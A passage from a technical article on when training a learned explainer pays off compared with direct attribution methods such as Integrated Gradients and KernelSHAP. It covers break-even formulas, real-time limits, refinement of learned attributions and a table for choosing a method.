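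The checks on a learned explainer also take time. Training it again with another random seed doubles the training time and therefore the break-even number. Reference scores can also be slow to compute. Covert and colleagues used a million KernelSHAP samples per image, which would take more than two days for 200 images at 1,000 model passes per second.

If the direct method also runs on a share $p$ of all inputs after release, the saving per explanation shrinks and the formula becomes

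$$N^* = \frac{T}{(1-p)\,c_d - c_e}$$

Checking AHA against IG on 5% of images raises the break-even number, measured by elapsed time, from 69,000 to 73,000. Regular checks on a small sample therefore take little time compared with the initial training.

### When response time decides

Sometimes the total time is irrelevant because each explanation has to arrive quickly. Menadjiev and colleagues report that their full calculation takes 17.9 seconds for one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. A heart beats roughly once a second, so a single processor would fall further behind a live recording with every beat. Their learned explainer is about a thousand times faster and could keep up. If explanations have to be live, training may be justified even for a single patient, as long as the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

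The limit should be an absolute time. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, points out that the ratio of explanation time to prediction time can mislead when predictions are very fast. If a prediction takes 20 microseconds and an explanation takes 2 milliseconds, the explanation is 100 times slower, but an analyst would not notice the delay. KernelSHAP took about 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Jethani and colleagues' test, which is too slow for someone waiting at a screen. IG took about 0.05 seconds, so a response limit would seldom rule it out for a model of that size.

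A service can also shorten the wait by running the steps of IG in parallel on several processors, which may be simpler than training and maintaining a second network.

### Refining a learned first guess

Refining the explainer's scores is a middle option between accepting them as they are and running a direct method from the beginning. AHA, for example, uses the target model to improve its first map in a series of steps, and most of the improvement comes in the first three.

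Three refinement steps raise the time per image for ViT-B/16 from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds, about twice as long as IG takes. Refining every image therefore never saves time compared with IG. It can still save time compared with slower methods. Schinagl and colleagues put the break-even point at about 1,240 images against MDA, 26,000 against TIS and 52,000 against ViT-CX.

Refining only the doubtful images takes much less time. If a fifth of the images get three steps, the average is

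$$0.8 \times 0.016 + 0.2 \times 0.547 \approx 0.122 \text{ seconds}$$

This is about half the time that IG takes, and the break-even number against IG is about 126,000 by elapsed time. It is hard to know which images are doubtful, though, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test their uncertainty signals on image explainers. The signal that compares 20 copies of the explainer also multiplies explainer training time by 20, while the learned signal needs only one extra network.

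Their own method of blending learned and sampled scores needs only the target model's outputs. On Yelp reviews, they blended the scores for 60% of the inputs and kept the fast explanation for the rest. In a test that removed the highest-scoring tokens, the results for the top 30% of tokens were close to those of a Shapley calculation that requires much more computation. AHA's refinement needs gradients from the target model, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only predictions.

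### Choosing a method

The table applies only if an attribution is the right tool for the question. Any volumes it gives are rough guides based on the image classifiers above, and users should recalculate them from times measured on their own model.

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-off audit of a few thousand predictions | IG, with more steps until the scores settle | At 0.251 seconds each, 5,000 images take 21 minutes, far less than training. If the audit needs Shapley values, training on noisy scores can help with as few as 250 images. |
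| High-volume service with a stable model | Learned explainer, with a direct method on a small sample | Hundreds of thousands of explanations can repay the training, and regular checks add little. |
| Model updated weekly | IG, unless the weekly volume exceeds the break-even number or responses must be faster | Each update requires new training and new checks. An explainer from the previous week may describe the old model. |
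| Query access only | KernelSHAP or permutation sampling for a few inputs; for many, an explainer trained on the model's outputs | IG and AHA need gradients. Sampling takes hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, so training can pay early, if suitable inputs are available. |
| Decision that needs guaranteed properties | IG with a documented baseline and a completeness check, or exact Shapley values if there are few features | A learned explainer only approximates these properties, and a higher volume doesn't change that. |
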